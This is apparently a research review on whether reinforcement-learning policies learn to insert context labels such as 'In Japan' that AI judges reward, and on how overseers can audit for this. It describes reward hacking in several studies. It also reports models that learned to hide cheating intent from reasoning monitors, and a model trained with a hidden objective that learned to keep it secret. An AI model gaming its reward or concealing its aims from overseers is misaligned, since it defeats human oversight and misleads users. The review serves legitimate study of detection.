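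Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's answers would suit a proper label test, especially those from the second set of scenarios, where models made more mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 100 percent on medical honesty when the stakes were high but 8.8 percent when they were low, although the duty to be candid was the same. A researcher could add "As a matter of medical ethics" to the wrong answers, delete similar phrases from the right ones, and have the judges rescore the actions.

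### Where a direct test exists

Culture is the only one of these contexts in which researchers have removed the label from answers and rescored them, and they used only correct answers. In medicine, researchers edited answers by adding clinical items, not the name of the field or the patient's group. For audiences, researchers compared answers that recite the profile with answers that don't, but they didn't edit an answer to create two versions of it. For law, finance and other fields, there is no direct test of a label in the answer.

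General surveys of judge bias don't fill these gaps either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has a category called context bias, but it covers influences from outside the answer, such as telling the judge what most people think.

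## Do models trained by reinforcement learning learn to insert the labels?

Policies learn to insert words that a judge rewards, at least when the reward is large. It is less certain that they learn to insert context labels such as "In Japan", because nobody seems to have counted the labels in a model's answers before and after training. There is good reason to expect it, since a label is easy to write, while the policy may not have learned the correct local rule. Training on rubrics has also produced medical answers that score higher but suit patients less well, though naming things probably explains only part of that.

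### What the training objective favours

The usual objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is the weight the developer gives the penalty. One can write down the policy that does best on it. If a policy is already the best possible, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve it, and that is true only when this quantity is the same for every answer:

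score − β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Solving for the probability after training gives:

probability after training = constant × probability before training × exp(score / β)

Suppose naming the country adds b to an answer's score, whatever else the answer contains. The formula then multiplies the odds of naming it by exp(b/β). Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.05 when they trained policies against 17 reward models. With that value and an invented bonus of 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. A policy that named the country in 10 percent of its answers (odds of 1 to 9) would then name it in about 45 percent (odds of 7.4 to 9).

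Correct answers also earn points, so the formula favours them too. How common they become depends on how often the policy was right to begin with. The table uses the same β and assumes that a correct answer earns 0.2, twice as much as the label.

| Behaviour | Rate before training | Bonus | Ideal rate after training | Chance of at least one in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the country | 10% | 0.1 | 45% | 81% |
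| States the right custom, which it sometimes recalls | 10% | 0.2 | 86% | 81% |
| States the right custom, which it hardly knows | 0.1% | 0.2 | 5% | 2% |

This evaluator prioritizes substance over labels, and a policy that sometimes produces the correct custom learns to state it. But a policy that rarely produces it is still wrong 95 percent of the time after training. If labels and correctness are unrelated, the share of its answers that both name Japan and are wrong rises from 10 percent to 43 percent.

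*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a similar argument about rubrics. A reminder to drink water can score as highly as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and a language model can write the reminder without any clinical reasoning. In the formula, an easy behaviour is one the model already had a fair probability of producing before training.

The numbers rest on strong assumptions. The bonus must be the same for every answer, the label must not come with other features that affect the score, and training must continue until it reaches the best policy, which real runs may not do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a penalty with β = 0.04, and the policy stayed close to the untrained model in its scores and answer length. With that penalty, the formula would have allowed a bonus of 0.1 to raise the label rate from 10 percent to 58 percent.

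GRPO can have the opposite effect, because it divides each score by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 counts as 0.5. With β = 0.05, the odds of naming the country grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the ideal policy names it almost every time. Some developers leave out the penalty, as in the main runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Without it, the best policy gives only top-scoring answers, so a label bonus of any size is enough to put the label in them. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of the change than its size in a real run.

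A policy also has to produce a label before training can reinforce it. If 10 percent of answers carry the label at the start, a group of 16 answers has an 81 percent chance of including at least one labelled answer (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A group of eight, the size used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, has a 57 percent chance. At a starting rate of 1 percent, the chances fall to 15 and 8 percent. But the runs in that paper drew eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, so even a label in 1 percent of answers would appear about five times per step.

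Labels can spread even if the evaluator ignores them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones name the country. With an evaluator that scores only correctness, each right answer gets a credit of +1 and each wrong one −1. The labelled answers total +2 and the unlabelled ones −2, so training reinforces the label along with the facts. A rise in labels during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the evaluator rewarded them.

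### Planting a preference in the judge

Researchers can test whether a policy will pick up a rewarded word by rewarding one on purpose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. Another checks only for a planted feature, and the system adds 0.5 to the score if that judge finds it. The bonus is large, since the researchers count any answer with a rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

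The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench. In separate runs, they planted a bonus for particular words, blessings and other kindly phrases, self-praise, or a fixed structure. Because the bonus is separate from the rubric score, they can see when the model starts optimizing for the bonus. They date this to the step when the average bonus reaches roughly a fifth of its maximum and the feature is also common among the top-scoring answers.

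| Planted preference | Dataset | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which the policy took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed structure | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessings | VerInstruct | not given | never |
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
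| Fixed structure | HealthBench | not given | never |

The policy learned fairly early to insert the rewarded words on both datasets. On HealthBench, these words were a family of closing phrases. On VerInstruct, automated auditors that read the training logs described an answer style that used the word "empower" excessively.

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. On both datasets, preferences with higher ratios emerged sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task reinforces such features along with the useful behaviour, much as in the example of the eight answers. The evidence is weak, since each dataset has only three points and random orderings would fit the pattern on both datasets about once in 36 times.

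The model's ability to produce a feature also mattered. When the researchers told the untrained model to produce each feature, it used the right words in all 300 trials but the fixed structure in only 66 percent. The structure was also the preference that spread most slowly after the policy discovered it. Ability was not sufficient, however. The model could add blessings in 99 percent of trials, but it never learned to add them on VerInstruct, perhaps because they rarely appear in its usual responses to instruction-following tasks.

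By these standards, context labels should be easy to learn. A model can write "In Japan" in any answer, and it probably does so fairly often when someone asks about Japan. Labels probably also accompany correct answers, since a model that identifies the country is more likely to get the custom right. Both points are inferences, because CHERRL did not test the names of countries, audiences or fields.

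Training with the word bonus left the policy worse than the untrained model on one benchmark but not on the other. On IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training without a planted preference raised this to 33.3, and training with the word bonus lowered it to 27.3. On HealthBench the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 44.4, so training with the bonus still improved the policy, but by about a third as much as training without it. Biddulph and Carroll use a narrow definition of reward hacking, in which the true reward must fall. Compared with the untrained model, the VerInstruct policy, which was tested on IFBench, fits this definition and the HealthBench policy does not.

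CHERRL shows more directly than any other experiment here that a policy can learn a word because a judge rewards it. It can't show whether a realistic bonus would be enough. The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the policy discovered the rewarded word sooner when the bonus was larger. Even the smallest bonus, 0.3, is about four times the 0.073 that naming a clinical item earned in the edits made before training. A planted bonus is also applied consistently, whereas a real judge's preference for a label probably varies from one answer to the next.

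### Rubric training without a planted preference

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B without planting any labels. Training ran for 300 steps on medical prompts, with the ordinary weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. A judge that took no part in the training then scored the model in two ways. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the same kind of measure that training had optimised. Appropriateness is its score on a set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training.

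Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same happened with a model twice as large and with every random seed. In a rerun, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

The trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long response. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

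The researchers found little evidence that longer answers caused the drop in appropriateness. Halving the limit on answer length made the answers 42 percent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out length completely. The training data didn't cause the drop either, since teaching the model to imitate the example answers that came with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The researchers attribute the drop to the way the criteria add up, and grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together did recover about a third of the loss.

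The naming edits made before training can help show how much of the collapse came from names. If names were the main cause, appropriateness should have fallen most in the domains where naming an item raised the score most.

| Domain | Points gained by naming an item, before training | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +16.0 |
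| Science | −0.8 | −11.2 |

Medicine fits, since it comes first on both measures, but science doesn't, because appropriateness fell by 11 points there even though naming earned nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to science policies adding real but unrequested material instead of empty names. That is plausible, but if it is right, a fall in appropriateness isn't evidence that a policy has learned to name things. None of these figures counts the unused names in the trained answers.

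Mahmoud and colleagues come a little closer to answering this question by measuring which criteria a medical model learned to meet. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based ones reward it for avoiding something, such as an error. After training, the model met 42.5 percent of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6, and 49.6 percent of the absence-based ones, down from 51.6. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern from separate training runs on the same rubric collection, with a rise of 15.0 points for presence and a fall of 3.2 for absence.

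A better judge didn't remove the problem, though people usually worry that such gains come from a weak one. In the medical run with the stronger of Mahmoud's two training judges, three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On 7-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The drop in factual correctness matters most, because it suggests that the policy was adding wrong claims as well as unnecessary ones.

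However, presence-based criteria also include those that require a specific fact. These carry about half of the weight in these rubrics, so a large part of the gain may have come from stating facts rather than from naming. Mahmoud and colleagues themselves describe the link between presence-based criteria and lower quality as a correlation.

One of their results suggests that the policies exploited whatever mistakes the judge made, rather than learning to favor naming the topic. Credit for the topic alone barely changed as a share of the training judge's mistakes, although mistaken credit of every type became more common during training. That share should have grown if the policy had learned that naming the right topic was the easiest way to earn undeserved credit. With the weaker judge, the proportion of newly earned medical credit that the three stronger judges rejected grew from 39 to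 65 percent.

Training on a sum of criteria can also go well. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about long documents. Its reward was the fraction of criteria it met, but each rubric had at least seven criteria, and at least five had to cite specific values from the document. Reinforcement learning raised the share of test tasks on which the model met every criterion from 13.7 to 16.9 percent. For a version already trained on example answers, the share rose from 22.8 to 24.6 percent.

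With 1,899 tasks, the smaller of these gains could be due to chance, but the larger one is less likely to be. A model can't meet a criterion that asks for a particular figure by naming the document's subject, and meeting only the easy criteria isn't enough to pass them all. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that policies learn to name things where the rubric gives credit for it, but it doesn't test that idea, because the tasks and models differ in too many other ways.

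### What the trained answers look like

The best single example of this behaviour comes from *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to write made-up scientific abstracts to match a specification. Each specification lists eight attributes, such as the research area and the organism. Another language model reads the finished abstract and infers its attributes, and the reward is the share that match the specification.

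One order asked for a neuroscience abstract about fruit flies, based on laboratory experiments at the level of cells. During training, the model answered with one 16-word sentence about synaptic plasticity in *Drosophila* larvae. Real abstracts in the dataset are about 300 tokens long. The sentence scored 8 out of 8, although it contained no method, data or finding.

The sentence names the organism, and words such as "experimentally" and "synaptic" hint at the approach and the field, but it doesn't state all eight attributes. One requirement was that no disease come up, which a sentence meets by not mentioning one. Nothing in the sentence corresponds to the required sample size, replicates of cells or animals, so the model that checked the attributes must have inferred it from the rest.

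Other evidence from the same run suggests that this was not an isolated case. As the share of matching attributes rose, the texts became much less similar to real abstracts, as measured by MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text resemble each other. Hu and colleagues describe the short summaries as a way of exploiting the reward. The example shows a policy learning to signal a context instead of writing the text that the context called for. But made-up abstracts can't be right or wrong in the way that advice about tipping can, so the example doesn't show a policy attaching a label to an error.

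The nearest case from a professional field is *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded surface features of legal writing. These features made an answer look like a lawyer's work whether or not it was correct. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7 percent.

The researchers attribute the entire drop in accuracy to the format of the answers. The reward favoured long answers, which left no room for the line with the final "yes" or "no". We can't tell from this whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. Accuracy of 50 percent is also about what guessing would achieve if the two answers were equally common, so the model may have had little reasoning ability to lose. The experiment does show that a reward for looking professional can lead a model to leave out the one part of an answer that the user needed. Because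 the researchers wrote the reward by hand, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges reward the same features.

Policies find easy ways to raise the reward in other settings too. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved documents supported. A model can raise this share by copying sentences from the documents instead of writing its own. Every standard method in the comparison raised the reward, but two judges that compared whole answers preferred none of them to the untrained model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward for supported claims rose when a model added true but irrelevant claims.

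In both of these cases the extra material was accurate, so a check for errors would have missed it. A context label is also easy to add and usually accurate. "In Japan" correctly describes where the visitor will be eating, even when the advice that follows is wrong.

### The one training run about culture

Zhang and colleagues looked for reward hacking in a policy trained on cultural questions, so their run is the most relevant by subject. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using the small generative model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reward model, and tracked the run for about 250 steps. The training reward peaked near step 100 and then fell steeply, and the reward on a separate set of questions also fell. The policy's entropy, which measures how random its word choice is, dropped at first and then rose steadily from about step 50.

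They call the combination a "classic signature of reward hacking". In their account, the policy first learned real cultural patterns, then abandoned them after finding a loophole that let simple or random answers earn the reward.

The fall in reward is evidence against this account. A policy that has found a loophole in its evaluator should earn more from that evaluator, as the policies in CHERRL and the legal experiment did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) includes this in its definition, which requires a high reward from the training judge and a large gap between that judge's score and a stronger judge's. Falling reward and rising randomness look more like unstable training, which a small judge's inconsistent verdicts or poorly chosen settings could cause. The policy may have exploited some weakness before step 100, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a stage at which the training reward rose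 while an independent measure fell.

They also give no count of cultural labels and no examples of what the policy wrote late in training. If there was a loophole, labels are not the likeliest candidate, because in the label test, removing the label changed this reward model's scores less than rephrasing did, and changing the language changed them far more. That test used log probabilities instead of the verdicts that served as the reward in training, so it is only a rough guide to what the policy could have exploited. The run is weak evidence of reward hacking and no evidence about labels.

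### Counting the labels

The missing experiment is a simple comparison between two copies of a policy that answers questions about local customs. Researchers would train one copy against an evaluator whose label effect they had already measured, and the other against the same evaluator with that effect removed, for example by deleting the country's name from each answer before scoring it. They would train each copy with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

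After training, they would sort each copy's answers to new questions into the four groups from the tipping example (right or wrong, with or without the label). Comparing the two copies matters because GRPO spreads credit across the whole answer, including a label that happens to accompany a correct one. If both copies name the country more often, this is probably the reason. If only the copy trained on the original scores names it more often, the policy has learned the label because the evaluator rewarded it. The visitor is worse off if that copy also gives fewer right answers than the other copy, or than it gave before training.

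A stricter version would train only on questions that the policy always gets wrong. Every answer in a group would then be equally wrong, so a label could not gain credit by appearing with a correct answer. If the policy still learned to write "In Japan", it would be adding the label to wrong answers. Other features, such as tone and length, would still affect the score, so this version needs the same comparison copy.

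Counting the labels takes little work. About 700 answers from each policy would give a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share of answers that contain a label. Zhang and colleagues have already trained copies of one model against 17 different reward models. If they kept those policies, they could count the labels in each one's answers and check whether the reward models with larger label effects produced policies that use more labels. The reward models differ in many other ways, so a correlation would not prove the cause, but the check would be the first direct look at whether training teaches models to insert the labels.

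## How can overseers detect it?

If overseers measure labels and correctness separately, they can detect a policy that names the context without getting it right. Some checks a developer might try first are weak. A judge from the same family as the training judge may miss most of the damage, and judges' explanations seldom mention the feature that changed the verdict.

### An audit in three stages

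Nobody seems to have published an audit of context labels, so this one combines methods that researchers have used on other faults.

Before training, the overseer measures the evaluator's label effect by having it score right and wrong answers with and without the label. The result can depend on whether the evaluator scores answers one at a time or compares them in pairs. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges that rate recorded speech, changing one property of a clip at a time. One judge gave a clip and a louder copy identical scores, but preferred the louder copy when it compared the two directly. A small label effect could go undetected in the same way when a judge grades text from 1 to 5. The overseer should therefore try both formats, and give more weight to the one that training will use.

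During training, the overseer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and has each one answer the same questions, none of which were used in training. The questions need local answers that someone can look up, such as the legal drinking age or the number for an ambulance. For each checkpoint, the overseer records the share of answers that contain a label and the share that are correct. The overseer should decide which phrases count as labels before seeing any results. Early checkpoints deserve the most attention, because in the medical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the damage came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

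After training, the overseer deletes the labels from the untrained and trained policies' answers and scores the answers again. Here is an example with invented scores.

| | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as written | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Labels deleted | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Labels account for 0.06 of the 0.10 gain. If the trained policy is no more accurate than before, the other 0.04 must come from something else, such as length or tone. This test works best on questions that already name the country, because those answers stay almost as clear without the label. It will miss a policy that has switched to subtler signals, such as prices in yen or the names of local agencies.

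### How many answers does a count need?

Suppose 10 percent of the untrained policy's answers contain a label, and the overseer wants to notice if the rate reaches 20 percent. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two rates. A standard formula gives the number of answers to collect from each checkpoint:

answers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 answers per checkpoint. Each should answer a different question. Ten answers to each of 20 questions give the overseer less information, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

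Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. If the overseer compares ten checkpoints with the untrained policy, the risk of at least one false alarm could approach 40 percent. Cutting the risk for each comparison to 0.5 percent solves this, but the overseer then needs about 330 answers.

Measuring accuracy takes a larger sample than measuring label use, because the changes that matter are smaller. Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent takes about 1,090 answers per checkpoint. With only 200, the overseer would probably notice label use doubling but would miss that fall nearly four times in five. Knowing how often wrong answers contain a label is also useful. If 30 percent of answers are wrong, collecting 200 wrong ones takes about 670 answers.

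### Why doesn't a rising label rate prove anything?

Training can make a label more common even when the evaluator penalises it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". In a test of the word itself, four reward models gave lower average scores to answers that contained it. But when they scored the policy's own answers for best-of-N selection, the answers with the word got higher average scores because they were better in other ways. Training on the selected answers would therefore make the word more common.

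"In Japan" could spread in the same way, without any label bonus, if answers that name the country are more often right.

Accuracy narrows down the explanations. If labels and accuracy both rise, the policy may have learned more about Japan, although a label bonus could also be contributing. If labels rise and accuracy stays the same, a bonus is more likely, but visitors are no worse off. If accuracy falls, visitors are worse off, but the labels may not be the reason, since longer answers could also contain more mistakes. To find the cause, the overseer needs the rescoring test and, if possible, a second copy of the policy trained without the label bonus.

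A flat label rate doesn't rule out the problem either, because a policy that already names the country in 95 percent of its answers can hardly name it more often.

### Which judge should check the result?

A developer might pick a second judge from the same family as the first because it is already at hand. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the risk. The judge in training was Doubao-mini. Afterwards, the researchers scored the same medical answers with its relative Doubao-lite and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes from another developer. The table shows the change in score from the untrained to the trained policy, in points out of 100.

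| Judge | Coverage of each conversation's own rubric | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | +17.7 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |

Both judges recorded a loss on the physicians' criteria, so the held-out measure worked even with the related judge. But a developer who saw only the first row might well accept a loss of 8 points for a gain of 18. According to the second row, the model has become much worse at tailoring its answers to patients.

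The gap between the judges also grew during training. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model on 27.5 percent of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. For the trained policies, that share was 44 to 46 percent. The policies may have learned to write what judges in the Doubao family accept. Answer length may be part of the reason. In three comparisons between versions of the training method, Doubao-lite favoured the version that produced longer answers, and the difference was much smaller with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

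DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect judge. On a measure of agreement with physicians where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 across all the criteria, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. Scores from different judges can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but gave the untrained model 33.7 on the physicians' criteria, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 54.1. An overseer who switched judges halfway through could mistake that difference for a collapse in performance.

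Overseers can also show a judge two answers without a rubric. The researchers did this with 300 comparisons per domain, presenting each pair in both orders and excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model in the remaining comparisons.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
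| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges detected the problem without a rubric, as did the three leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used. In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. The paper's appropriateness score for science fell by 11.2 points, which supports GPT-5.6-luna's conclusion. A developer who had used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have concluded that training had gone very well. Someone needs to read the answers when judges disagree this much.

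Choosing a judge from another model family may not remove the label bonus. In Zhang and colleagues' label test, the large Qwen and Llama models both reacted more to a missing label than to a rewording, so the overseer should measure the second judge's label effect too. Where a list of correct local answers exists, checking against it is safer than relying on either judge.

### Can people from outside the culture catch a labelled error?

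People who don't know Japanese custom probably can't catch the error by reading the answer, because "In Japan, restaurants expect a tip of about 15 percent" is fluent, specific and plausible to anyone from a country where people tip. This is an inference, and the closest evidence is about other kinds of error.

Some of that evidence suggests that people fall for easy cues as well. Huo and colleagues had 15 listeners compare clips, counting a tie as half a win. A louder copy of the same recording won 61 percent of the time with the listeners, though on only 12 pairs of clips, and 58 percent with the AI judges. The listeners were less swayed than the judges when one clip expressed the same meaning in richer wording. That clip won 55 percent of the time with the listeners and 71 percent with the judges. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also cites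 earlier work in which training on human feedback made answers more convincing to people but no more accurate.

Local experts can miss labelled errors too. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese health rubrics, five wrongly adapted criteria went unnoticed until the final review.

A direct test would ask raters in Japan and elsewhere which of two answers about tipping in Japan is right. In some pairs neither answer would name Japan, and in others only the wrong one would. Suppose raters abroad choose the wrong answer 50 percent of the time when neither answer names Japan and 70 percent of the time when only the wrong one does. Naming Japan would then have misled them in an extra 20 percent of pairs. Raters in Japan should do better, but the test might show that naming Japan sways them on rules they know less well.

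Until someone runs it, overseers can reduce the risk by giving raters the correct rule. This works for drinking ages and ambulance numbers, but less well for tone or politeness, where a rater needs to know the culture.

### Do explanations reveal what moved the verdict?

Studies of other cues suggest that overseers may not be able to detect the label bonus by reading the explanations many judges give for their verdicts.

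Five of the speech judges that Huo and colleagues tested explain their verdicts, and the researchers searched those explanations for words naming the feature they had changed. Making a clip louder affected the verdicts, but none of the explanations they checked from one judge, UniSRM, used words such as "loud" or "quiet". Words for added silence or richer content appeared in at most a few percent of explanations. The explanations discussed naturalness, clarity and prosody, whatever had changed. Repeated speech was a partial exception. Four judges' explanations mentioned it in 5.7 to 27.9 percent of cases, but a mention didn't reliably show whether the judge had penalised the repetition.

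Gupta and colleagues told judges how the scores would affect the model under evaluation, which made the judges more lenient. One judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers searched 4,560 passages of this reasoning for signs that the judge had considered the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading the reasoning can't reveal this kind of bias.

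That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The keyword search would miss any paraphrase outside its list. It may also not have worked as intended, because it found no matches even though the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to turn up by chance in thousands of passages about dangerous requests. And most verdicts didn't change. Even the largest shift, 9.8 percentage points on 150 answers, is a net change of about 15 verdicts, and there was an influence to mention only in the passages for those verdicts.

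The influence of a context label could be harder to spot in a judge's explanation than the influence of loudness. Loudness is not a good reason to prefer a clip, but a judge can present the label as a merit, for example by praising an answer as "culturally specific". The overseer would see the cue but mistake it for a sound reason. It would be better to compare the judge's explanations for two copies of the same wrong answer, one with "In Japan" and one without. If the praise appears only for the labelled copy, the label prompted it.

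The policy's own reasoning may be more revealing if it includes a statement like "the grader wants to see the country", but training can remove such statements without removing the behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent. The researchers recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

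An overseer who finds a policy reasoning about labels should correct the evaluator and leave the reasoning alone. If the reasoning never mentions labels, that is only weak evidence that the policy isn't using them to gain reward, because a policy can learn to write "In Japan" out of habit without reasoning about it.

### What can an audit find without knowing what to look for?

Everything so far assumes that the overseer already suspects context labels. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such a fault without a hint. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, because it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked.

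Several of the invented biases involve context. Reward models supposedly favour answers that give a country's population whenever they mention the country, travel advice that recommends bottled water even where tap water is safe, and answers about law that tell the user to call 911 about a crime. The population figure resembles a context label, since it shows attention to the country without helping the user. The bottled water advice resembles a labelled error, because it sounds local but doesn't account for local facts.

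Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, with one kind of interpretability tool off limits | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

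The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these documents spelled out the biases and may have made the task unrealistically easy for teams with the data. A real label bonus would probably leave no such text, only a slight tendency for the chosen answers in the preference data to name the country. The fourth team, whose position may be closer to an outside auditor's, identified less than 15 percent of the behaviours.

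Auditors also could not explain a strange habit just by noticing it. The model often put countries' populations in brackets, and some auditors spent time searching the figures for coded messages. An auditor who sees "In Japan" in every answer could just as easily miss the reason for it.

The researchers also trained the model to keep its objective secret, and the result resembles what Baker and colleagues found. On prompts designed to make it confess, the share of replies that discussed reward model biases fell from 39 to 3 percent during reinforcement learning. Over the same period, the rate at which the model exploited the 47 trained biases rose from 33 to 37 percent.

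The biases were fictional, and real reward models penalised answers that exploited them, so the game tests auditors and gives no evidence about actual evaluators. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model for others to test auditing methods on.

### Searching for biases automatically

A fixed list of biases goes out of date. When Fein and colleagues tested five good reward models for known faults, they also found new ones, including a preference for the style of particular language models. Several methods from 2026 search for such faults automatically.

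Wang and colleagues use a language model to propose biases that a reward model may have. It reads the reward model's scores for a batch of answers and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the reward model scores the results. The method keeps features that raise the score but that a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavorably. It then generates variations on the best candidates and repeats the process.

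The researchers ran this search on a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, with 20 topics. It produced 17 final candidates, and 10 held up on new questions. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. A more relevant one came from questions about events that never happened, where the reward model seemed to score answers higher if they quoted a named official or agency. The researchers then added invented details to answers. This raised the reward model's scores by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the invented details in only 16 percent of pairs. A specific name can evidently raise a false answer's score, at least on questions of this kind.

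The same study shows why overseers should search one context at a time. The reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of questions. Averaging over many topics could likewise hide a bonus for naming Japan.

This method could still miss context labels, because it discards any feature that the stronger judge rewards. The judge may reasonably prefer a correct answer that includes "In Japan", since the label makes the answer clearer. If the judge also gives wrong answers credit for the label, the two evaluators agree and the search finds nothing. To find such labels, overseers could run the search only on wrong answers and replace the judge with a list of correct local answers.

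An automatic search has already found something close to a context label. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They checked each explanation by adding the feature it described to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. From 50 pairs of answers scored by an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspicious preferences, including one for "contextual mirroring", which means repeating the user's details without adding insight.

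In one example, a user says that a model used to be 68 percent accurate and should reach about 70 percent after an update, then asks what to expect. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The mirrored version first restates the old figure and the expected improvement. Like "As you are a beginner", this opening shows that the responder has noted the user's situation. Both versions are correct, so the example doesn't show whether mirroring would also help a wrong answer.

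The explanations need testing too. Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of the explanations from the fully trained explainers passed both checks, with the score rising when the feature was added and falling when it was removed. The rest sounded plausible but failed at least one check. An overseer should treat an automatic explanation as a hypothesis and measure the label effect directly.

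Other methods don't need the reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for features that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. On one part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, nine of the ten strongest signals concerned length and formatting, which matches known biases. Before training a reward model, a developer could use the same search to check whether the answers people prefer name the country more often. The search couldn't show whether the reward model then learned to reward naming the country.

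To check the policy, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model with the version it started from. The method runs both on the same ordinary text and records which possible next words training has made more likely at each position. Words that keep appearing in this record hint at what the model learned. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In models with hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases, and using text in many languages revealed more of the behaviours that depend on language.

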